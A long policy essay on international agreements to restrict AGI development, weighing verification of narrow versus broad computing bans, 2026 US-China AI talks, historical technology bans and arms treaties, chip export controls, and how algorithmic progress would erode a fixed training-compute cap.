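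The secrets that inspection could reveal seem to be a serious problem for an AGI-only agreement, because inspectors would need constant access to data centres that hold company secrets and perhaps military ones. They would also learn where the most valuable sites are and something about how to attack them. Cryptographic methods might one day let an owner prove how much training took place without revealing what the model was, but governments would first have to trust those methods.

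In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors have to look more closely when outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart, and a close look exposes many more secrets when the technology is built deeply into the economy and the armed forces. Agreement is least likely when both are true.

AI chips come close to this worst case. The same chips can be used to run a chatbot, plan a military campaign or train AGI, and the data center that houses them looks the same from outside in each case.

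### When a broad ban is easier to check

A broad ban can avoid part of this problem by forbidding facilities whatever their use. If all large data centres were illegal, inspectors would only have to find one to show a violation, often without entering it. Miotti notes that large data centres draw as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite images. Advanced fabs are hard to hide for similar reasons. The United States and China could check such a ban largely with their own satellites and would not have to let each other's inspectors in.

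The advantage in verification lasts only while the ban has few exceptions. Armies need chips for radar and missiles, and weather services need supercomputers. If a treaty allows a fab to make military chips, inspectors must again enter a secret facility to check that it is not also making AI chips. A ban that covers ordinary computers is also much harder to verify than an AGI-only agreement, because satellites cannot detect laptops.

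If negotiators prefer a broad restriction, it would therefore most plausibly be a limit on the size of data centres, with hardly any exceptions. Suppose that members would keep this agreement 90% of the time, but would keep an AGI-only agreement only half the time because they could not check it. With the earlier figures, and a 30% risk whenever an agreement collapses, the average risk is 7.5% under the broad ban and 20% under the AGI-only agreement. The broad ban would then reduce risk by as much overall even if its chance of being agreed were only 44% of the AGI-only agreement's. Better checks might also raise that chance, since governments prefer to sign what they can verify.

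Governments might also choose a broad ban because they are in a hurry. After an AI disaster, two presidents could agree within days to switch off every large data centre, but their diplomats could take years to agree on what counts as AGI. The claim that governments able to accept a broad ban would choose a narrow one holds only if they have time to design the narrow one. They could still replace the broad ban later if both countries were still willing to cooperate.

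### Is coordination really so difficult?

Many people who worry about AI have treated a worldwide agreement as hopeless. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, challenged them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that they were happy to try designing a superintelligence that is perfectly good, but dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. She had no strong view on whether to slow AI down, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

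Grace thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country signs a treaty and must resist the temptation to cheat. People also coordinate without a world government. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anybody wants to. People avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it is not done. Some rules about what people may say in public survive because anyone who fails to condemn an offender risks being condemned too. Grace also lists ways to slow AI without a treaty, such as persuading researchers to refuse dangerous work or restricting trade in chips.

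She suspects another mistake, treating a partial obstacle as no obstacle at all. A regulation that stops most dangerous projects is still useful, and a temporary delay may still last long enough to matter. Her point also weakens the case for a broad ban. Someone who wants to destroy every computer because a treaty might miss a few projects is also treating a partial obstacle as no obstacle.

The comparison with sand works only if AGI is obviously bad for whoever builds it. One reader objected that nobody builds a doomsday machine in a single step. Developers decide whether to build an AI 1% better than the last one, and the result is usually better pictures or protein predictions. Nobody knows which step will be fatal. Even if 99 companies refused to take the next step, the hundredth could take it unless somebody had the power to stop it.

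Another reader objected that government leaders do not share Grace's fear. He thought most policymakers found the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress, and that the American and Chinese governments also feared each other. He argued that if scientists and officials thought the danger was high, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on safety research, as they do on subsidies for chip factories. He recommended producing more convincing evidence, and warned campaigners that if they pretended to have more support than they did, they would try the wrong things.

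This reader thought the leaders were in the top row of the table above, and Grace thought they could be in the bottom one. Better diplomacy might make a great difference to leaders who put the risk at 30%, but it would make little to those who put it at 5%, because they would want to build even if they trusted the other side completely. The objection was strong in 2022 and is weaker now that presidents discuss superintelligence at summits, although they may not be willing to give anything up to avoid the danger.

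### What the public wants

Other readers answered that ordinary people were already afraid, and that politicians might follow them. Opinion surveys support the first claim. In April 2023, 69% of Americans surveyed by the polling company YouGov supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever, and 5% wanted fast, unregulated development.

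These answers depend on the wording. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans a differently worded question about a pause in 2023, 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 18 points lower than in YouGov's poll. Readers of Grace's essay pointed out that most people have not thought much about AI policy and form an opinion on the spot, and that support for a costly programme can collapse when the pollster mentions higher taxes. Surveys about slowing AI test support for a proposal that demands little of respondents, who might answer very differently if it included their phones.

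China may be harder to persuade, at least through its public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China mostly reach richer people in cities, so the Chinese figure may not represent the whole country. Because the Chinese government does not have to win elections, it could sign a treaty without much public support, but it is also under little public pressure to do so.

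According to Miotti, supporters of a ban on superintelligence now include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to a Democratic president, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. He also cites more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have called for binding limits. He concedes that most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously and that the US government has little interest in international cooperation.

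### Could the heads of AI companies arrange it?

In April 2026, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why agreeing to pause AI should be so difficult. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all said that AI could be a huge danger to humanity, and all of them are building it. If the four met and decided to pause together, Grace doubted that anything could stop them. They are rich and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. They would also need China's leader to agree. Grace asked whether he really could not be reasoned with, or whether the four had nothing he wanted.

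Her questions are useful because answering them requires people to name the obstacle. Four executives could probably pause their own companies, though doing so by private agreement might raise problems under competition law. But only governments can promise that the American military will stop, or let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The executives could ask for both much more forcefully than they have, and officials would find it harder to dismiss the danger if the people building AI asked to be stopped.

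The larger problem is that the executives do not want to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

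Only one of these reasons is about coordination. A treaty that China demonstrably kept would remove the fear that an authoritarian state would build AGI first, but Amodei would still want the benefits and think them achievable. To change his mind about a ban, someone would have to convince him that AGI is more dangerous than he thinks or that its benefits can wait. If other leaders think as he does, progress on inspections alone will not produce an agreement.

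Amodei does want to slow down. Under his earlier plan, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would control the pace of AI, and the United States would work with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. In his new essay, he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and control the general pace of progress. According to Common Dreams (2026), the law might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, and the government could block models it judged unsafe.

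Anthropic has adopted a milder version on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Altman, a rival of Amodei's, called the same day for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, with the limits rising as safety measures improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his colleagues, also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

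These proposals have attracted little support so far, although by Barrett's reasoning they should attract more than an AGI-only agreement, which would require far more of the companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. Representative Casar repeated his call for a ban. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but did not trust its source. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have done none of what Amodei proposed.

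Bullock's complaint shows that governments also have to work out whether companies mean what they say. A company that expects Congress to do nothing risks little by calling for strict laws. A six-week delay is better evidence because Anthropic gives something up, though not enough to show that it would accept a ban. As a clearer test, Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

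### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but no public account of their meetings mentions a ban. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

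Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two countries to guard against shared risks, avoid misunderstandings and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to keep competing and warned against illusions about their differences.

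Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the clearest commitment, which Bessent described afterwards as an agreement to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

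Taken literally, Xi's words could justify a ban on any AI that people cannot control. But nearly every AI company says it wants AI to stay under human control, and a promise about military decisions leaves both countries free to train whatever they like. Neither commitment comes with published inspections. We would expect this from Barrett's trade-off, since both governments joined and neither gave up much.

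The United States and China have not settled what "superintelligence" means either. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Trump and his officials use the word for AI in general. A treaty forbidding superintelligence would need a much narrower definition, and American legislators have already had trouble agreeing on one among themselves.

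Chips remain the main dispute between the United States and China. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would go on restricting sales of advanced chips to China. This suggests that access to advanced chips is one answer to Grace's question about what China's leader might want. Inspections under an AGI-only agreement would give the United States less reason to keep chips out of China, so it could offer to sell China some in return for accepting inspections. Amodei's plan would rule out that offer, because he wants to cooperate with China while keeping the export restrictions.

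Modest talks may still help. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 workshop on AGI and the great powers, recommended that countries begin by cooperating on concrete issues with lower stakes, so that officials would get to know each other and build institutions they could use later. At the summit, farm trade was much easier to settle than AI or chips, and George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought that easy results could build trust.

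An incident channel, through which governments tell each other about AI accidents, could build trust for an AGI agreement if both sides used it honestly. Each time one government admitted an accident, the other would have a little more reason to believe its later promises, and both would learn more about how dangerous the systems are. In the stag hunt, trust in the other side and fear of the systems both make restraint more likely. But the channel could fail its first real test if a government hid an accident to protect its companies.

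## What past bans on technology show

Past bans on technology are a partial test of the claim that narrow bans are easier to agree on and keep than broad ones. Two cases from Asian history are the usual examples of a whole society giving up a powerful technology, but historians dispute the popular version of both.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

A 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the Japanese case famous. He argued that Japan stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely free of them. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, explains that Japanese historians reject this. In 1588 the country's ruler did order peasants to surrender their guns, swords, bows and spears, but in practice his officials mostly sought swords, to distinguish warriors from everyone else.

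Peasants kept guns to hunt and protect their crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors owned 200. Domains registered the peasants' guns, and villages decided who could use them. One village refused to renew a man's permission because villagers thought he was selfish.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted the manufacture of guns more than their ownership. Gunsmiths in the main centres needed official approval for their orders. In Sakai, production fell from nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer around 1700. Scholars disagree about why. The end of a long civil war may have made guns less useful, but the scholar Alexander Astroth, quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the government deliberately ended gun-making and innovation. The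 blogger agrees that peace alone is not an obvious explanation.

Japan's policy on guns was closer to a licensing system than a ban. It lasted about two and a half centuries, partly because Japan fought almost no foreign wars in that time. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to get modern guns.

After its defeat in 1945, Japan adopted a strict ban on civilian guns, with exceptions such as licensed hunting weapons. According to Enomoto, the Allied occupation forced the ban on a reluctant government. By March 1946 the authorities had collected more than 800,000 guns, and in some areas troops searched homes themselves. Japan kept the ban after it regained independence in 1952. So a broad ban can last once people are used to it, but Japan adopted this one only because it had lost a war and was under foreign occupation.

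### Ming China's ocean voyages

Ming China had two separate policies on seafaring, which the popular story confuses. In 1371, the first Ming emperor banned private sea trade. *Introduction*, an overview of maritime East Asia, lists going abroad without permission, building ocean-going ships, trading with foreigners and helping smugglers among the things he forbade. Offenders could be put to death and their families banished. Separately, the court stopped sending state fleets across the Indian Ocean after Admiral Zheng He had led seven huge ones between 1405 and 1433.

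The ban on private trade was broad, and it worked badly. Smuggling spread, many local officials and military officers took part in it, and some smugglers became pirates when coastal forces interfered. The court legalised private trade in 1567.

The decision to stop the state fleets lasted much better. Officials resented paying for the voyages out of taxes while the emperor kept the proceeds. When an eight-year-old came to the throne in 1435, they dissolved the naval offices and began scrapping or converting the ships. According to Macmillan's *Zheng He’s Voyages*, the last large ships were broken up for timber after 1474, while private merchants kept trading. Some later emperors wanted to send new fleets, but none succeeded.

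Ming China found it easier to stop its treasure fleets, an enormous project that only a government could afford, than to stop thousands of people from making money by smuggling in small boats. Training a leading AI model today is more like sending a treasure fleet, but it could become more like smuggling if better methods let people do it with little hardware. The comparison is limited because officials stopped the fleets to save money and keep control of the budget, and they did not have to persuade a rival to stop too. Portuguese ships did not reach the Chinese coast until about 80 years later.

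### Four narrow treaties

Modern treaties are a better test because governments had to agree on them. All four in the table are still in force, and nearly every country belongs to each.

| Treaty | Forbids | Leaves legal | Members | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Nuclear power, and the weapons of the five countries that had tested them before 1967 | About 190 | Inspectors account for nuclear material |
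| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Making or storing germs and toxins as weapons | Medicine and defensive research | Nearly 190 | No routine inspections |
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in stages | Refrigerators and sprays that use other chemicals | 198 | National reports and measurements of the air |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Making, storing or using chemical weapons | The rest of the chemical industry | 193 | Declarations and factory inspections |

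Each treaty banned a technology but left the related industry legal, as an AGI-only agreement would leave most computing legal. This probably made the treaties easier to sign, but countries have complied with some better than others.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon expanded its secret bioweapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The convention's members later drafted an agreement to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose secrets without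 reliably catching cheats.

A large programme in ordinary-looking laboratories stayed largely hidden for about 17 years, which is a bad precedent for the ban on research in MIRI's draft agreement. That ban would also depend heavily on whistleblowers to find forbidden research. The agreement's controls on chips have a better precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its inspectors also count something physical and scarce.

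Nuclear inspectors did not discover that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. Many countries then accepted stricter inspections. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s.

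The Chemical Weapons Convention had to define what it banned, as an AGI-only agreement would. It forbids any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even one not yet invented, and requires factories to declare certain listed chemicals above set quantities. An AGI treaty could similarly combine a general ban with limits on training, as Miotti's draft does. The convention also lets factory owners cover sensitive equipment during some inspections. Protecting secrets might be harder in a data centre, where the secret is what the chips are calculating.

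By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. But international investigators blamed the government of Syria, which joined in 2013, for an attack with the nerve agent sarin in 2017, so Syria had evidently not declared everything.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have halved production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by the end of the twentieth century. As substitutes improved and the evidence of damage grew, members agreed to end production altogether. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In Barrett's theory, penalties of this kind make joining worthwhile. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern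 China by measuring the air, and emissions then fell, but nobody can detect a secret AI training run that way.

### When governments tried something broader

Nuclear arms control offers the most direct comparison between a broad plan and a narrow one. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Governments later agreed on narrower measures, beginning in 1963 with a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

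A broader ban has sometimes been easier to check. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with ordinary explosives. A ban on only the nuclear missiles would have been harder to check, because inspectors could not easily have told them from the others by sight. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. This supports the idea that a ban on all large data centres could be easier to verify than a ban on AGI alone. But both countries could use missiles launched from ships and aircraft instead, while a data centre ban would leave a weather service with no substitute for its supercomputer.

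### Cold War limits on computers

Governments have also restricted computers, but only those of other countries. In the late 1940s, the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep useful goods from communist countries. *Computers and the Cold War* describes how CoCom's embargo once covered everything from needles to anchors but was narrowed mainly to high technology. By the 1970s, European companies wanted to sell computers in the East. To keep Britain cooperating, the United States let it export slower machines while strictly controlling faster ones. CoCom could not force members to comply, as Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, so it had to settle for limits they would tolerate.

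Some of these sales came with an early form of compute inspection. According to *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023), the Nixon administration raised the speed above which a computer needed a special export licence in March 1974, but strengthened the checks after a sale. Western inspectors based permanently in the Soviet Union could visit the computers and reduce the power of any that exceeded the agreed limit.

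The Soviet government presumably accepted such intrusive inspections because it wanted the computers. That is encouraging for a bargain in which China accepts inspections in return for American chips. But as an American panel pointed out in 1976, Soviet engineers might learn to design and build their own computers by running and maintaining advanced ones, and no inspector could prevent that.

Many companies evaded the controls, often at little risk. In *Circumventing restrictions*, Lotysz describes a firm that exported more than $800,000 worth of data-processing equipment to Poland and other restricted countries in 1974. The authorities acted only after counting 55 violations. They fined the firm's president $10,000, little more than 1% of the sales, and suspended his export rights for five years.

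ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* finds that only one evasion of the controls provoked a strong American response, although others directly helped Soviet missile and aircraft designers. In that case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied $17 million worth of computer-controlled machine tools in the early 1980s, which helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Critics put the damage at $30 billion, but Merton considers this exaggerated because the estimate assumed the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet.

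It is hard to tell how much the embargo delayed the Soviet Union. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet chip-making was eight to nine years behind the American industry, but it listed export controls as only "possibly" a cause and put more blame on poor management. Soviet organisations were also slow to use the technology they did get. According to Merton, many of the 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold the country stood idle, and a 1975 survey, years after the sale, found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied designs by hand.

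Partial access to Western computers may even have held the Soviet Union back. Its 1970 plan called for a 260% increase in computer production, which its factories could not deliver. Leese describes how the government bought Western computers, copied IBM's designs and gave up most of its own. This saved money at first, but Soviet engineers were then always working on designs that the West had already replaced.

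Soviet leaders also restricted computing at home. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, told an American visitor that small children in the United States played with computers, while his own defence ministry did not have one in every office. He said that the state could not make computers widely available "for reasons you know well". He thought his country would need a generation or two to match American weapons. His remarks suggest that a broad restriction could leave a country behind rivals that did not share it, and that each country in an agreement would therefore watch the others closely.

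CoCom lasted until 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022, the United States began a similar policy towards China, restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Companies could still sell ordinary processors and weaker AI chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of this equipment, added their own controls in 2023. American officials review licence applications and investigate suspicious sales, though they rarely see where a chip ends up.

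Chip designers immediately worked around the limit. The first rules covered only chips that both calculated and exchanged data quickly, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which was as fast as an H100 at AI calculations but exchanged data more slowly. When the United States banned the H800 a year later, Nvidia designed the weaker H20. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December, President Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. The limit had been tightened twice and loosened twice in just over three years, and the loosening had more to do with trade than with new evidence about the danger.

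Smuggling has been substantial. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would fill seven clusters of 20,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries, which the original rules did not forbid.

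The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers somewhat. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, far fewer than its American rivals were using. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, though Chinese developers would probably have been somewhat behind anyway.

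China has been replacing American chips with its own. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, few by Nvidia's standards. Huawei had also obtained more than two million chip components from TSMC through other companies, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Later in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, even though the United States had allowed its sale. Reuters reported in December that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, but that it had not yet made a working chip.

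Controls can also hurt the country that imposes them. Merton gives the example of satellites, on which the United States tightened export controls in 1999. The US share of the world commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, partly because European competitors gained customers.

CoCom and the chip controls both deny hardware to a rival while leaving the countries that impose them free to build whatever they like, so they provide little evidence about whether governments would restrain themselves. They may also make smuggling look harder to stop than it would be under an agreement, because China has no reason to help the United States catch smugglers. Its police might help if China wanted to keep the agreement. But the chip controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would also have to be monitored under any later agreement.

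### How far the cases carry over

The potential gains from AGI are much larger than those from most of the things governments have banned. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had thousands of nuclear ones, and CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes. Grace acknowledges that biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful, but she also lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, though it might make a country more competitive and no worldwide treaty forbids it.

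Her examples show that a ban can hold despite economic pressure, but the pressure to build AGI is probably stronger. A government that modified embryos to produce better scientists would have to wait more than 20 years for the benefits, while one that built AGI might see them within months.

Most bans also dealt with something that already existed, so negotiators knew what they were forbidding and had usually seen the harm it did. There are a few exceptions, such as the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anybody had stationed one there, and the laws many countries passed against human cloning before anybody had cloned a person. The ban on modifying human embryos meant to be born has failed once, when a Chinese scientist produced gene-edited babies in 2018, for which he went to prison. That violation did not endanger the world, but a single violation of a treaty against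 AGI might. If a treaty had to prevent every failure, even the Non-Proliferation Treaty would count as a disaster, because four nuclear-armed countries are outside it.

The known cases are not a random sample. People who want to slow AI look for successful bans, and failed attempts are easily forgotten. Suppose governments had tried to restrain 50 technologies and succeeded with ten. If writers remembered all the successes but only five of the failures, the success rate would appear to be 67% instead of 20%. Successes may also be overlooked, because a technology that people abandoned early may never become well known.

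The nuclear comparison has less of this problem, because many of the same governments considered both a broad plan and a narrow treaty for the same technology. But more than 20 years passed between the two, and in that time the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and came close to war over Cuba. They may have signed the treaty as much out of fear as because its terms were narrower.

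## How long each restriction would hold

A ban on AGI would probably become harder to enforce every year, as better methods reduced the hardware that AGI needs. This is the best reason to want a broad computing restriction. The treaty against CFCs has not become much harder to enforce, because making CFCs takes much the same equipment as it did in 1989.

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if all the powerful groups agreed not to build AGI, they would only postpone the danger of AGI destroying the world. Computers keep getting cheaper and researchers keep publishing better methods, so weaker and weaker groups could eventually build it. He guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. To remove the danger, he argued, people would have to bring hardware and software progress to "complete severe halts across the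 whole Earth".

If Yudkowsky is right, an AGI-only agreement that lets research continue will eventually fail. A broad restriction that limits only hardware will eventually fail too, because researchers could keep improving methods for the remaining machines. One reader accepted his premises but thought people drew too gloomy a conclusion from them. Slowing even one developer might gain years, because only a few are in the lead and the field has overlooked simple but important ideas for decades. A delay could be enough if people used it to learn how to build AGI safely.

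### How a fixed cap loses force

Suppose that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A cap of *C* FLOP will then allow what a run of *G* FLOP achieves today after

*t* = ln(*G*/*C*) / ln *r* years.

MIRI's draft agreement would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs have probably already exceeded 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so *G*/*C* is about 100. If *r* is 3, the cap will allow a model as good as today's best after 4.2 years.

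Governments could respond by lowering the cap by the same factor every year. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would also have to reduce the number of chips people may keep without monitoring. That limit starts at 16 H100s (about 190 gaming cards or 20,000 smartphones). The table shows how quickly this limit would have to fall at four published rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 10^24 FLOP does what 10^26 does now | Limit shrinks to one gaming card | Limit shrinks to one smartphone |
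|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 4.8 years | 9.0 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, inspectors would have to register gaming PCs within five years and phones within nine. By then, the AGI-only agreement would have become a broad restriction on computing.

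The table understates how long the cap would hold, for two reasons. First, models trained with 10^26 FLOP are already on sale, and MIRI would let people keep using them, so the cap would not fail as soon as it allowed someone to train another. If AGI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods (an assumed figure), the times in the second column would double. Second, the times are calculated as if research continued as usual, which MIRI's draft would forbid.

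### Where the rates come from

The lowest rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho has since described the study's weaknesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). For instance, he and his colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

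Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six times a year. They used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is here a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

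This result depends heavily on the choice of Meta model family. LLaMA 2 gives a factor of four, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Allowing for all the uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50.

The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for least compute. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60.

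Some of Scher's lines were based on very few models, and they ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One critic took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, and blamed two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. Without those two, Scher got 44 instead of 60, but the median stayed at 16. The critic agreed that three was too low and made a forecast that implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. Scher's own guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

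Scher's rates are higher partly because he included later stages of training. His figures also include some gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI describes an early example in which a small model kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Some recent models may also look better than they are because their developers prepared them for the tests.

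The rates of 16 and 60 probably exaggerate how fast a cap would weaken while everyone obeyed it, because nobody can distil an AGI before somebody has built one. If one violator built AGI and others could copy its answers, the higher rates would become much more relevant. Ho's best guess for all of training is about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. At ten times a year, the hundredfold gap would close in two years.

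### How far a research ban would slow progress

Nobody has tried a worldwide ban on AI research, so any estimate of its effect on these rates is a guess. If it halved the pace of progress, all the times in the table would double. If it cut the pace to a tenth, 4.2 years would become 42, and 1.7 years would become 17.

A training cap might itself slow progress, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23 FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, and a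 cap would stop runs from growing.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, or by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Epoch AI calculates that their results imply a factor of about 2.2 a year at 10^23 FLOP. That is still well below the usual estimates, but it is based on experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP and on other people's estimates of the effect of better training data, which may explain much of the progress. Gundlach's later paper, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a factor of 1.6 a year with the amount of data and model size held constant.

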